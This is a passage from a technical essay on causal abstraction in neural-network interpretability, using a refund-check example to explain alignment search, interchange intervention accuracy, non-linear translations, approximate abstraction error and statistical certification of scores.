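A third possibility is that the model adds in some other way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model might move six steps around a circle of twelve months, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and convert that to February.

Just before a group of neurons in layer 18, DAS could swap either the starting month or the number of months to add, with more than 95% success. After these neurons, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and swapping the result began to work instead. The two quantities had merged into one, much as A and B do when a network computes their count.

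The researchers copied the merged state into ordinary addition problems to find out what it held. This gave the state a second output, a number. The model produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but the model gave different numbers for them, so the state contained more than the final month. In the refund example's terms, it was closer to a count than to a verdict. Swaps between questions about months could not have shown this.

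### Which assumptions the price-tagging result needs

A high IIA shows that the swaps had the predicted effects. Concluding from this that Alpaca uses these two checks requires further assumptions, and Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state them openly. They audited ten interpretability papers, including the one on Alpaca. They judged that the Alpaca paper's abstract makes a causal claim implicitly and that its main text only partly discusses the necessary assumptions. They also found no test that could have refuted those assumptions, and concluded that the paper partly treats IIA as a substitute for stating them.

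The audit is limited because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person rated them. In a second audit of 30 papers, two people rated the abstracts and often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. But they agreed that none of the 30 had a section devoted to its assumptions.

The audit lists two assumptions for causal abstraction, one of which is that the search finds a real alignment rather than a product of its own training. The judgement on the Alpaca paper seems too harsh on this point, because the alignments in Alpaca held on new prompts and those in the random network did not.

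The other assumption is that the network still matches the causal model under intervention. The criticism is stronger here because the experiment tested only some of the interventions that the two-check model allows.

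## Recovering separate checks from a fused representation

The pair network has no alignment with the fine model, because A and B need separate groups and the network has only one inner unit. But that unit holds both results, so we may be able to separate the two checks again by describing its state with different variables.

### Translation

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues translate a model into new variables using a one-to-one map τ between complete states of the old variables and complete states of the new ones. To compute a new variable, we translate the current state back into the old variables, apply the old mechanisms, translate the result forward and read off the value. The paper proves that the translated model always responds to interventions as the original does, which isn't guaranteed when variables are merged.

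Intervening on a new variable usually changes several old ones. After the network computes its old variables, we translate them into the new ones, overwrite the one we want to change, and translate everything back. DAS does this when it swaps a block of rotated coordinates.

Their example is a variant of the 20-degree network from the first section. If we call its two binary inputs A and B, its hidden units are

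y₁ = A cos 20° + B sin 20° and y₂ = −A sin 20° + B cos 20°,

and it grants a refund when (cos 20° + sin 20°)·y₁ + (cos 20° − sin 20°)·y₂ equals 2. These weights undo the rotation, so the weighted sum is simply A+B. The table shows what happens when we try to move A from a source with (A,B) = (1,0) into a base with (0,1), for which the fine model predicts a refund.

| State of the hidden units | y₁ | y₂ | Weighted sum | Decision |
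|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1 | no refund |
| Source | 0.94 | −0.34 | 1 | no refund |
| Base with y₁ from the source | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.77 | no refund |
| Base with A from the source | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2 | refund |

Copying A gives the right decision, while copying a unit gives the wrong one. In the last row, each unit has a value it had in neither run. Changing A from 0 to 1 adds 0.94 to y₁ and subtracts 0.34 from y₂, whatever B is, so A corresponds to a direction across the two units.

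The pair unit needs a different translation. It holds 2A+B, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. These values are 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, so the first digit is A and the second is B. Geiger and colleagues discuss a decimal version, in which an intervention fixes one digit of a whole number and leaves the others unchanged. As with ordinary interventions, we can set two different digits in either order with the same result, and setting a digit again replaces its first value.

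For the unopened item bought 40 days ago, the pair unit holds 1, or 01 in binary. Setting the first digit to 1 gives 11, which is 3, and the output unit grants a refund, as the fine model predicts. The other settings work too, because the unit's four values correspond one-to-one to the four combinations of A and B. After this translation, the pair network implements the fine model. A rotation could not do this, because an invertible linear map can only rescale a single number.

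The two checks have four possible combinations of results, but the count unit has only three values and the verdict unit has only two. Neither unit can correspond one-to-one to the four combinations, so no translation of these units alone recovers both checks.

In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues combine translation with the earlier definition. A high-level model is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network. Whether a model qualifies can depend on which translations we permit. For the pair network, the high-level model qualifies if we permit every invertible map, but not if we permit only linear ones.

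### Two equality checks in a trained network

Trained networks often need a translation. The standard demonstration uses the hierarchical equality task, which involves deciding whether two pairs show the same relation, as the logic circuits in the first section do. The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983. Humans and chimpanzees can learn it, but pigeons have not. Some researchers argued that it requires symbolic reasoning and that neural networks would not generalise correctly. Networks did learn it, which raised the question of whether they check each pair and then compare the two results.

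Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who tested this on a trained network could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to the two checks. The two-check algorithm matched the network only after they rotated the space of a hidden layer. This agrees with research from the 1980s, which found that training tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information.

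Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with a three-layer network that had 16 units in each layer and answered more than 99% of cases correctly. Groups of single neurons generally gave the poorest match. Rotations did better, but their IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as one would expect if the network had largely merged the two results by then. Replacing the rotation with a flexible non-linear map made IIA nearly perfect in every layer. Either the map found two checks that were still there in a less accessible form, or it rebuilt them from whatever the layer contained.

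### Undoing a fused answer

One of the two logic circuits from the first section shows how a translation can rebuild a check. Let E₁ be 1 if the first pair matches and E₂ be 1 if the second pair does. The final answer is E₁ XNOR E₂, where XNOR is the operation that gives 1 when its two inputs are equal. Geiger and colleagues' circuit M* has two inner variables, and its output copies the second:

D₁ = E₁ and D₂ = E₁ XNOR E₂.

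M* computes D₂ directly from the four inputs, and none of its variables holds E₂. We can still recover E₂ because it always equals D₁ XNOR D₂. The final answer is the same as E₂ if the first pair matches and the opposite of E₂ otherwise. Keeping D₁ and replacing D₂ with D₁ XNOR D₂ therefore translates M* into the circuit with two separate checks.

To set the first check to 0 in M*, we have to make two changes. We hold D₁ at 0, and we make D₂ the opposite of E₂, because 0 XNOR E₂ is 1 exactly when E₂ is 0. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't. Then D₁ is 1, D₂ is 0 and the answer is no. With the first check set to 0, neither pair counts as matching, D₂ becomes 1 and the answer becomes yes. To set the first check to 1 instead, we hold D₁ at 1 and make D₂ equal to E₂. (The paper gives this second recipe for setting the check to 0, which is a slip.)

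Overwriting D₁ alone would have no effect, since nothing in M* reads it. The recovered check influences the answer only because the intervention also rewrites D₂. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that one might have a strong intuition that M* doesn't carry out the two-check algorithm, which matters for what "implements" should mean.

### The same circuit with "and"

In the refund version of M*, D₁ = A, D₂ = A∧B, and the output copies D₂. The table compares what the two kinds of circuit retain.

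| A | B | A XNOR B | A∧B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If we know A and A XNOR B, we can work out B, because each combination of A and B gives a different pair of values. If we know A and A∧B, we can work out B only when the item passes check A. When it fails, the conjunction is 0 whatever the state of the seal. The pair (A, A∧B) therefore has three possible values while (A, B) has four, so no function of the two units can recover all four combinations.

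If the inputs and the output keep their meaning, B can't be recovered from the seal input either, even though the definition allows a translation to involve the whole state of the network. For any given purchase, D₁ and D₂ have four settings, and two of them lead to a refund because the output copies D₂. In the fine model, only one of the four settings of A and B leads to a refund, and a one-to-one map cannot match two settings with one. The equality circuits avoid this problem because two of the four settings lead to "yes" in both circuits.

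Whether we can recover a check from a fused value therefore depends on the operation that fused it and on what else the network stores. A count alone doesn't show which check an item passed, but if the network also stores A, we can recover B by subtracting A from the count A+B, which is a linear translation. To set A to 1 for an old, unopened item, we change A from 0 to 1 and the count from 1 to 2, and the network grants the refund.

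### Procedures that stop at the first failure

Losing B may not matter if the document never required it. If the clerk has to check the date first and stop at the first failed check, nobody inspects the seal of an old item. B then has a third value, "not evaluated".

| Purchase | Check A | Check B | A | A∧B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days ago, unopened | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| 5 days ago, opened | pass | fail | 1 | 0 |
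| 40 days ago, unopened | fail | not evaluated | 0 | 0 |
| 40 days ago, opened | fail | not evaluated | 0 | 0 |

The procedure now produces three combinations of results, which correspond exactly to the three states of (A, A∧B). On ordinary runs, we can therefore read everything the document requires from the two units. But if the clerk had to inspect the seal first, the document would require B's result for every item, and we again couldn't recover it from the two units for old items.

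Interventions set a further condition. In this procedure, B depends on A, because the clerk goes on to the seal only if the item passes the date check. Take the unopened item that the customer bought 40 days ago and set A to "pass". The clerk would now inspect the seal, find it intact and grant the refund. The network's response depends on where the fused unit gets its information:

- If the fused unit reads the unit for A and the seal, overwriting A with 1 changes the fused unit to 1, and the network grants the refund.
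- If the fused unit reads the day count and the seal directly, overwriting A changes nothing, and the network still refuses.

The first network carries out a slightly simplified form of the procedure. Its fused unit holds 1 if the item passed check B and 0 if it failed or never reached that check. Merging "fail" with "not evaluated" is harmless here because both lead to a refusal, and the unit for A still distinguishes them on ordinary runs. The network has counterparts for the date check, the seal check's dependence on it, and the decision.

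The second network has the same values on every purchase but lacks the dependence. Translating its two units cannot create the dependence, because both units, and any variable we compute from them, take their values directly from the purchase. In a larger network, the route from the day count to the fused unit might contain another copy of the date check, so an experimenter who finds that one representation of A has no effect should look for a second one along that route.

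### Why almost any algorithm fits almost any network

The refund units hold only a few values each. In a real network, a layer consists of many units that hold real numbers, and the layer may preserve far more than the checks. Sutter and colleagues prove that translation then becomes too powerful. They allow a separate invertible map for each layer, which may be as complicated as one likes but can't draw on other layers. They also consider only interventions with values that arise from real inputs, including values from runs with earlier interventions. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction-under-translation of any network, in this restricted sense, if five assumptions hold:

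1. The possible inputs are countable, which means one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All finite texts satisfy this.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same state.
3. From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
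5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that a real number can hold unlimited information. Because the inputs are countable, the layer states they can produce are countable too. We can therefore choose new coordinates for the layer so that each one alone has a different value for every such state. Any coordinate we assign to check A then identifies the whole input, and we can look up A's result from it.

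Next, we copy this coordinate from a source run into a base run with a different state. One coordinate now points to the source and the others to the base. No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which network state it represents. By the third assumption, some state leads to the output that the algorithm predicts. Since small changes to that state don't affect the output, there are uncountably many such states, and we assign an unused one to this combination. Repeating this for every possible swap gives a map that contains the algorithm's predictions.

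Suppose a layer of a refund network records the exact day count and the state of the seal, but the network never computes a separate result for the date check. The theorem's map can still make a swap succeed by sending the combination of "A from an item bought 5 days ago" and "everything else from an unopened item bought 40 days ago" to a state that triggers a refund.

For the pair unit, by contrast, setting A to "pass" for the old, unopened item gives the value 3, which the unit also has for every recent, unopened item. The network's behaviour on ordinary purchases therefore determines what happens after the intervention, and we cannot choose a convenient state when defining the map. The same is true of the equality circuit M*, where all four settings of D₁ and D₂ arise from ordinary inputs.

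The second assumption limits where the theorem applies. The verdict unit violates it because every refused purchase gives the same value. The two units that hold A and A∧B also violate it. No map of a layer, however complicated, can recover the result of B once the layer has lost it. But if a layer keeps all the information about the purchase, an unrestricted map can separate A and B even if the network never did.

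Language models seem closer to the second case. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct in every layer if it has random weights and unlimited numerical precision. For trained networks, this remains an assumption. Many networks set negative values to zero between layers, which can destroy information, but in the small networks they examined, they found no two inputs with the same state. When a network keeps all inputs distinct, the result of B is rarely missing in the strict sense, so finding it with a sufficiently flexible map is weak evidence that later layers use it.

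### What flexible maps can learn

The theorem shows that a map exists, but a researcher has to find it by training on a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tried this with three kinds of map: groups of single neurons, rotation-like linear maps, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be calculated exactly from their outputs. For the equality task, the main non-linear map had ten layers, more than the network it described.

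They also applied the maps to equality networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. In the first layer, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the two-check algorithm. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually began to score well too.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple. The algorithm's one inner variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order or in reverse the second time. With a non-linear map in the middle layer, IIA reached 100% in randomly weighted models of every size. Of the fully trained models, only the two largest had learned the task, but the algorithm could also be matched to the smaller ones, though less accurately. These results go beyond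 the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match before, during and after this improvement. Linear maps gave a nearly perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

A third algorithm for the equality task stores the first object in a variable and then computes the answer in one step. The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist if the assumptions hold, but training did not find one, and IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small, since further tests suggested that the network did encode the first object. A failed search with a flexible map therefore does not prove that the information is gone.

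### The case for linear maps and the objections

The obvious remedy is to permit only linear maps, as DAS does. The theorem then no longer applies, and the Pythia results suggest that linear maps are much less likely to find an algorithm in a model that hasn't learned it. The control experiment by Wu and colleagues on a LLaMA model with random weights also supports this.

There is also a reason to expect linear representations. A unit usually begins by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer, so it needs only one step to read a quantity that lies along a direction. If extracting a quantity takes a ten-layer map, the few layers that remain may be unable to use it. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear representations for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks, and they know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that is represented non-linearly.

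This record is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the studies searched only for linear representations. Sutter and colleagues argue more generally that we can't use a method that assumes linearity to determine whether networks are linear. Researchers have found nonlinear representations in smaller networks. In recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, a vector's direction encoded the symbol and its length encoded the symbol's position in the sequence, so no rotation could separate the two.

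Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. Language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as evidence against linearity. Geiger and colleagues describe such cases as linear features with more than one dimension. A rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and an experimenter can then swap that plane as a whole. But no single direction in the plane gives the day.

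In the refund networks, permitting only linear maps would exclude the translation of M*, which many people would welcome. If we draw the four settings of D₁ and D₂ as the corners of a square, that translation swaps two neighbouring corners and leaves the other two in place, which no linear map can do. But the restriction would also exclude the translation of the pair unit, even though that unit holds both results in full and the later layers respond correctly when we change either one. Under this restriction, a researcher would conclude that the pair network has no separate checks merely because of how the unit encodes two digits.

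Linear maps can overfit too. In some of the experiments, their IIA was higher than the network's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps may also have learned part of the task. They see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy and recommend deciding case by case. They find it intuitive that the Pythia results favour linear representations but say they can't justify this formally.

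Testing a map on new kinds of input seems more promising than choosing its form in advance. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names in the sentence task and tested it on another, IIA was low. An ordinary test set would not have shown this, because the maps did transfer to new sentences with familiar names. For a refund network, the corresponding test would be to train the map on purchases from some date ranges and then swap the checks between purchases from other ranges.

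## Measuring how nearly the checks are separate

A single failed swap rules out constructive abstraction, so a network that treats A and B separately in 999 of 1,000 swaps fails just like a network that never computes A. We therefore need to measure how far a network departs from the fine model.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, regard imperfect agreement as normal in science. Their main example is a climate model that reduces wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific to two variables, one of which indicates El Niño. The model predicts the effect of a change in the wind only roughly. The ideal gas law is also inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful.

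### Worst case and average

Constructive abstraction requires the network and the high-level model to give equal results under matched interventions. Beckers and colleagues allow the results to differ and measure the gap with a distance *d* between high-level states. When the network and the model share their inputs, as in the refund example, the worst-case error is

max d(τ(Run(*L* with *i*)), Run(*H* with ω(*i*))),

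where the maximum covers every input and every allowed intervention *i*. If this error is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction of the network. An error of 0 means that the abstraction is exact.

The researcher chooses the distance and can give a variable no weight if errors in it don't matter. For refunds, we count only the decision, so the distance is 0 if the two decisions agree and 1 if they differ.

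Geiger and colleagues define a more general measure that can average over interventions instead of taking the worst one. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, list its three ingredients: a function Sim that scores the similarity of two states, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S that combines the scores. The result is

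S over *i* drawn from P of Sim(τ(Run(*L* with *i*)), Run(*H* with ω(*i*))).

This becomes IIA if the interventions are swaps, Sim is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and S is the mean.

Suppose 95% of a shop's purchases pass each check, the checks are independent, and a researcher claims that the verdict unit carries A. If the base is unopened and the source is recent but opened, the claim predicts a refund but the network outputs a refusal. The worst-case error is therefore 1, the maximum, but the average error is only 9% because IIA is 91% at these pass rates. A researcher who accepts any hypothesis with an IIA of at least 90% would conclude that the network has a separate check A.

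Beckers and colleagues also define errors that combine a worst case with an average. One version averages the error over inputs and takes the worst intervention. If we treat each kind of source as its own intervention, the worst source is a recent, opened item. With that source, the network outputs "no refund" for every base, but the claim predicts a refund for every unopened base, so 95% of these swaps fail.

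Another version also averages over the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, weighting each by its probability. For example, one could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but this method gets little weight because a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do it. For refunds, "set A to pass" means copying from some source that passes A, and 95% of these sources are unopened. An unopened source gives the wrong result for the 5% of bases that are opened, and an opened source gives the wrong result for the 95% that are unopened. The error is therefore 0.95×0.05 + 0.05×0.95, or 9.5%.

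| Averaged over | Worst case over | Error of the claim that the site carries A |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | bases and sources | 100% |
| bases | kinds of source | 95% |
| bases, and sources with the same result for A | results of A | 9.5% |
| bases and sources | nothing | 9.0% |

The error drops when we average over sources, because recent, opened items make up less than 5% of them.

With a yes-or-no decision, the worst-case error can only be 0 or 1, so it gives no finer a measure than the exact definition. Averaging the error over bases for each kind of source seems more useful here. A network that fails only on a few odd inputs then has a low error, but the measure still detects the verdict unit.

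Researchers can also limit the interventions over which they take the worst case. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, define the overall error as the worst case over all interventional distributions, but allow researchers to keep only the meaningful or relevant ones. Whether a restriction is reasonable depends on the question. In an audit of the refund checks, excluding opened items as sources would be a mistake because it would remove half of the swaps that reveal the missing check.

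### The choice of swaps

When a verdict site is tested as if it held A, it fails only on discriminating pairs, so the claim reaches a 90% pass mark whenever these pairs make up at most 10% of the test set. If the unchanged network is used in a shop where 90% of purchases pass each check, IIA falls to 84% and the claim fails. By choosing the mix of pairs, a researcher could produce any score from 0% to 100%.

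Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, found a similar dependence in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. He reduced one of its layers from 512 units to 256 by several methods, then tested whether the smaller network responded like the original when some units took their values from another image. Each remaining unit was equally likely to have its value swapped.

| Method of reduction | Agreement, 10% chance of a swap | Agreement, 50% chance of a swap |
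|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that varied least | 99% | 69% |
| Merging units with learned linear formulas | 98% | 56% |
| Removing units at random | 95% | 52% |

All three reductions look faithful under mild swaps, but none does under severe ones. The method of scoring mismatches also mattered. In a separate test with a 50% chance of a swap, counting different answers gave 67% agreement, while a score based on the networks' output probabilities gave 58%. When the chance was 20% or less, Asiaee found no statistically detectable difference between the scoring methods.

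### Errors along a chain of models

Researchers often simplify in steps, for example from a network to the fine model and then to the verdict model. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that whether small errors at each step guarantee a small total error depends on how we measure error.

In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. They simplify the model by removing the influence of one air conditioner, then the other. They compare the models' predictions when both air conditioners are at their highest setting, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the total error is 1.52. The original model gives a 39% chance that the temperature is above the lowest point on its scale, compared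 with 0.01% in the final model. In other examples of this kind, the error of each step can be arbitrarily small while the total error is arbitrarily large.

Rischel and Weichwald therefore use the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose someone sees an outcome and has to guess which of two models produced it. The distance is 0 if the outcome gives no clue and 1 if it always gives the answer away. The error of a simplification is the largest distance for any intervention on the high-level variables. Each high-level intervention comes with a probability distribution over the low-level interventions that could carry it out. For a chain from *L* to *M* to *N*, they prove that

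error(*L* to *N*) ≤ error(*L* to *M*) + error(*M* to *N*).

The proof uses two properties of the distance. Going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly, and processing two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart. For the air conditioners, the steps now have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37, less than their sum.

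In the refund example, let ε be the fine model's error in describing the network. If the shop only needs a decision, merging the checks into a verdict adds no error, so the verdict model's error is at most ε. If the shop also needs a reason for each refusal, the merge adds its own error, and the bound becomes ε plus that error.

This bound applies only if ε covers interventions on both checks at once. The earlier network with a third unit for "fails both checks" passes every swap of a single check, so ε would be 0 if we tested only those. But the verdict model for the units that hold A and B fails in one of sixteen pairs, where we copy both units from a purchase that passes both checks into the run for a purchase that fails both. The two-check model's score of 0.86 in Alpaca doesn't give a bound for a verdict model, because Wu and colleagues moved only one check at a time.

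A low error for a merged model does not bound the error for the fine model. The verdict model fits both the network with separate units and the verdict network exactly, but the fine model fits only the network with separate units. Rischel and Weichwald require every high-level variable to have at least one low-level variable of its own, so no transformation leads from the verdict model back to the fine model. The inequality needs a chain of transformations, so it does not apply here.

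The order of the steps matters if we choose our own distance. Beckers and colleagues show that if we start with an exact abstraction and then change the high-level model by at most α, the total error is at most α. If we instead start by changing the low-level model by at most α, the total error can be as large as kα, where k is the greatest factor by which the translation stretches a distance. This factor can be large in a neural network. The network with the 20-degree rotation answers "true" when the sum of its hidden units exceeds 1.8, so a change from 1.79 to 1.81 flips the answer. Measured by this sum, the two states are 0.02 apart but their decisions are 1 apart, so k is at least 50.

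### An exact model of a different network

An approximate abstraction is easier to interpret if we can think of it as an exact abstraction of an idealised system. For example, to explain the ideal gas law, we can first imagine particles that collide without friction, then replace their energies with a temperature.

Theorem 5.6 in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* guarantees a similar idealisation when each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. If the high-level model is an approximate abstraction of the low-level one, and both have finitely many variables and values, then the high-level model is an exact abstraction of another low-level model. This second low-level model has the same variables, values and allowed interventions as the original, and only its mechanisms may differ. An algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of interventions times the number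 of inputs.

For example, we can give the verdict network an idle unit, which always holds 0 and affects nothing. The network now has enough units for an alignment with the fine model, so we assign the verdict unit to A and the idle unit to B. The alignment is very poor, but the theorem still applies because it sets no limit on α. The theorem gives us new mechanisms that make the verdict unit compute A, the idle unit compute B, and the output unit grant a refund when both hold 1. This is the network with separate units from the first section.

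The theorem therefore implies that some network with these units implements the fine model exactly. That network need not be similar to the one we started with, so the original may not implement the fine model even approximately. A researcher who wants to describe a trained network as "the fine model plus small deviations" has to measure the deviations separately.

Changing the high-level model instead doesn't always work. Beckers and colleagues give an example where X₁ determines X₂ and X₂ determines X₃. If we group X₁ with X₃, setting the group changes X₂, and setting X₂ changes the group. An exact high-level model would need two variables that cause each other, which their framework doesn't allow.

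The same problem can arise with refunds when a clerk stops at the first failed check. The result of A determines whether the clerk inspects the seal, which affects the result of B. If we merge A and B but keep "the clerk inspects the seal" as a separate variable, the merged model has a loop.

### Networks that merge only some of the time

An IIA of 70% could mean that the hypothesis is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or that it is misleading for every input. Pîslar and colleagues address this by using different causal models for different inputs.

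In one experiment, GPT-2-small was fine-tuned to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10 (1,000 possible inputs), and it learned the task perfectly. Distributed alignment search (DAS) was then used at each layer to look for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the total. Each number could be found separately up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. In between, the hypotheses about single numbers and pairs were only partly accurate, with no sharp change from one to the next.

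The hypothesis that a layer carries the total had perfect IIA in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it describes no intermediate step. The total is the output of the addition task, as the verdict is for refunds, so a perfect score at a layer doesn't show that the network has added the numbers by that layer.

To combine several models, they divide the inputs among them. An input activates only the inner variables of its own model, and the variables of the other models take an empty value. The procedure for dividing the inputs works as follows:

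1. For each model, draw a graph of the inputs like the one Li and colleagues used, but give a line weight 1 if swaps in both directions succeed, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.
2. Choose a minimum IIA. For each model, start with the best-connected inputs and add further inputs as long as the average weight stays at or above this minimum.
3. Assign the largest resulting set to its model, remove those inputs, and repeat.
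4. Give any inputs that are left to the trivial model.

The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned a non-trivial model, and its faithfulness is its IIA. To get a higher IIA, we usually have to assign more inputs to the trivial model.

In a second task, GPT-2-small evaluated 64 logical formulas, each with two truth values, an "and" or "or", and up to three negations. In layer 10, when the required IIA was 100%, individual models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, the individual models covered every input, so combining them gave no advantage. In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations also covered more inputs than individual models when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%.

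A refund network could mix strategies in the same way. Suppose it computes A and B separately for items up to 60 days old, but writes 0 into both units for older items without reading the seal. All its decisions are correct. The fine model works for swaps among the newer items, but it fails when we copy B from an old, unopened item into the run for a recent, opened one. A combined model that uses the fine model up to 60 days and the verdict model after that describes the network much better than a single average would. If 80% of items are at most 60 days old, the combined model has a strength of 80% and perfect faithfulness.

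But high strength and perfect faithfulness don't guarantee that the network has separate checks. A verdict site behaves exactly like A in swaps between two unopened items. In the shop where 95% of items are unopened, the procedure could assign all the unopened items to the hypothesis "this site carries A", with a strength of 95% and an IIA of 100%. Researchers should check that each set contains pairs of inputs that can distinguish the rival hypotheses. They should also test swaps between sets, because the procedure scores only swaps within a set.

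### Certifying a score

Researchers estimate IIA from a sample of swaps, although we have so far treated its value as exact. They often watch the results while deciding when to stop. Asiaee proposes a statistical method for this situation, called certified interventional fidelity. The researcher first states which distribution of inputs and interventions the claim is about and how to score each result between 0 and 1. The method then estimates the average score and gives a range for its true value.

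If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, a standard 95% confidence interval extends √(ln 40/(2n)) on either side of the observed average. The 95% guarantee fails if the researcher stops as soon as the result looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every swap. With at least 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher may stop at any time.

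The simplest confidence sequences are wide. A more efficient kind works like a series of bets against each possible value of the average. If the imaginary winnings against a value reach 20 times the starting capital, the method rules that value out. For the digit network with its least variable units removed, certifying at least 90% agreement under mild swaps took 64 tests with this method and 1,141 with the simple one.

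Researchers may also want to sample more of the swaps that are likely to fail. This would normally bias the average, so the method gives less weight to the swaps it chooses more often. It also draws a fixed share of swaps from the original distribution so that no single swap gets too much weight.

Suppose we test the verdict site as A, choosing half of the sources at random and the other half only from recent, opened items. These items now make up 52% of sources instead of 4.75%, so each gets a weight of about 0.09, and every other source gets a weight of 2. In 1,000 swaps, we would expect to see about 520 failures instead of 90, but the weighted error would still be 9%. Oversampling failures this way doesn't always save time when the goal is to certify a high score. For the digit network, adaptive sampling needed 131 tests instead of 64.

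A search over many locations needs a further correction, because the best of many scores is likely to be too high by chance. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error probability by the number of locations. With 100 locations, each interval would need 99.95% confidence to give 95% confidence overall.

If we kept the shop's ordinary purchases and the 90% pass mark, the method would certify the false hypothesis that the verdict site carries A. The true IIA under this hypothesis is 90.975%, and with about 19,400 swaps a standard interval is narrow enough to separate this from 90%. The certificate would be statistically correct, because the network and the hypothesis agree on more than 90% of such swaps. Asiaee warns that his method reliably estimates a chosen score but cannot establish whether the hypothesis captures the right causal structure. If we instead declare in advance that the claim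 is about discriminating pairs, every swap fails. After three swaps, the upper end of the standard interval for IIA is 78%, so we can reject the claim.

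## Whether a fused computation implements the written procedure

Suppose a network makes the right refund decision for every purchase but represents only the verdict. People who agree on these measurements can still disagree about whether the network implements the written procedure, because they mean different things by "implement". Some accept any computation that reaches the documented decisions. Others require a separate part of the network for each documented check. A third group thinks the answer depends on how the claim will be used.

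### The case for accepting the verdict

Every claim that a system implements a procedure leaves out some detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training neural networks. Adam is one version of it, with its own schedule for updating the weights, and running Adam also requires a specific learning rate. A programmer who runs Adam with a particular learning rate is still running stochastic gradient descent. Similarly, one clerk may read the date off a receipt and another may look it up in a database, and both carry out check A. If we can ignore how a clerk finds the date, we need a reason to care whether a network computes the two results separately.

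Philosophers have also given a reason to prefer the verdict. Stephen Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect: it should include what made the difference and leave out what didn't. In his example, a bird pecks at red things of any shade, so the cause of its pecking is that the thing is red, not that it is a particular shade. James Woodward, whose interventionist account of causation Geiger and colleagues build on, makes a similar demand. If a customer returns an opened item 40 days after buying it, the proportional cause of the refusal is V=0. The pair (0,0) is too specific, because (0,1) and (1,0) would also have led to a refusal. A=0 is also wrong, because this item would get no refund even if A were 1.

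But proportionality depends on the effect we want to explain. If the shop also has to give the full reason for a refusal, the proportional cause of that reason is the pair. If a network's only output is yes or no, the proportional cause never needs more than two values, whatever happens inside the network. In the price task, the boundary checks and the midpoint algorithm give the same verdict, so if proportionality settled what a network implements, a network that measured distances from a midpoint would implement the two boundary checks. We can use proportionality to choose what to cite when we explain a decision, but not to identify the procedure that produced it.

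### What a compiler may merge

Programmers accept merged checks all the time. A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions for a machine. If the source code tests whether x ≥ lo and x ≤ hi, a compiler can replace both tests with one:

(x − lo) ≤ (hi − lo).

This works because the numbers are unsigned. They can't be negative, so a subtraction that would go below zero wraps around to the top of the range.

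With the price task's bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 dollars converted to cents, the test becomes x − 350 ≤ 500. A price of 500 gives 150 and passes, and a price of 900 gives 550 and fails. A price of 150 gives −200, which wraps around to 4,294,967,096 in 32-bit arithmetic, so it also fails. Prices that are too low or too high fail the same comparison, and no step produces the result of the lower check alone.

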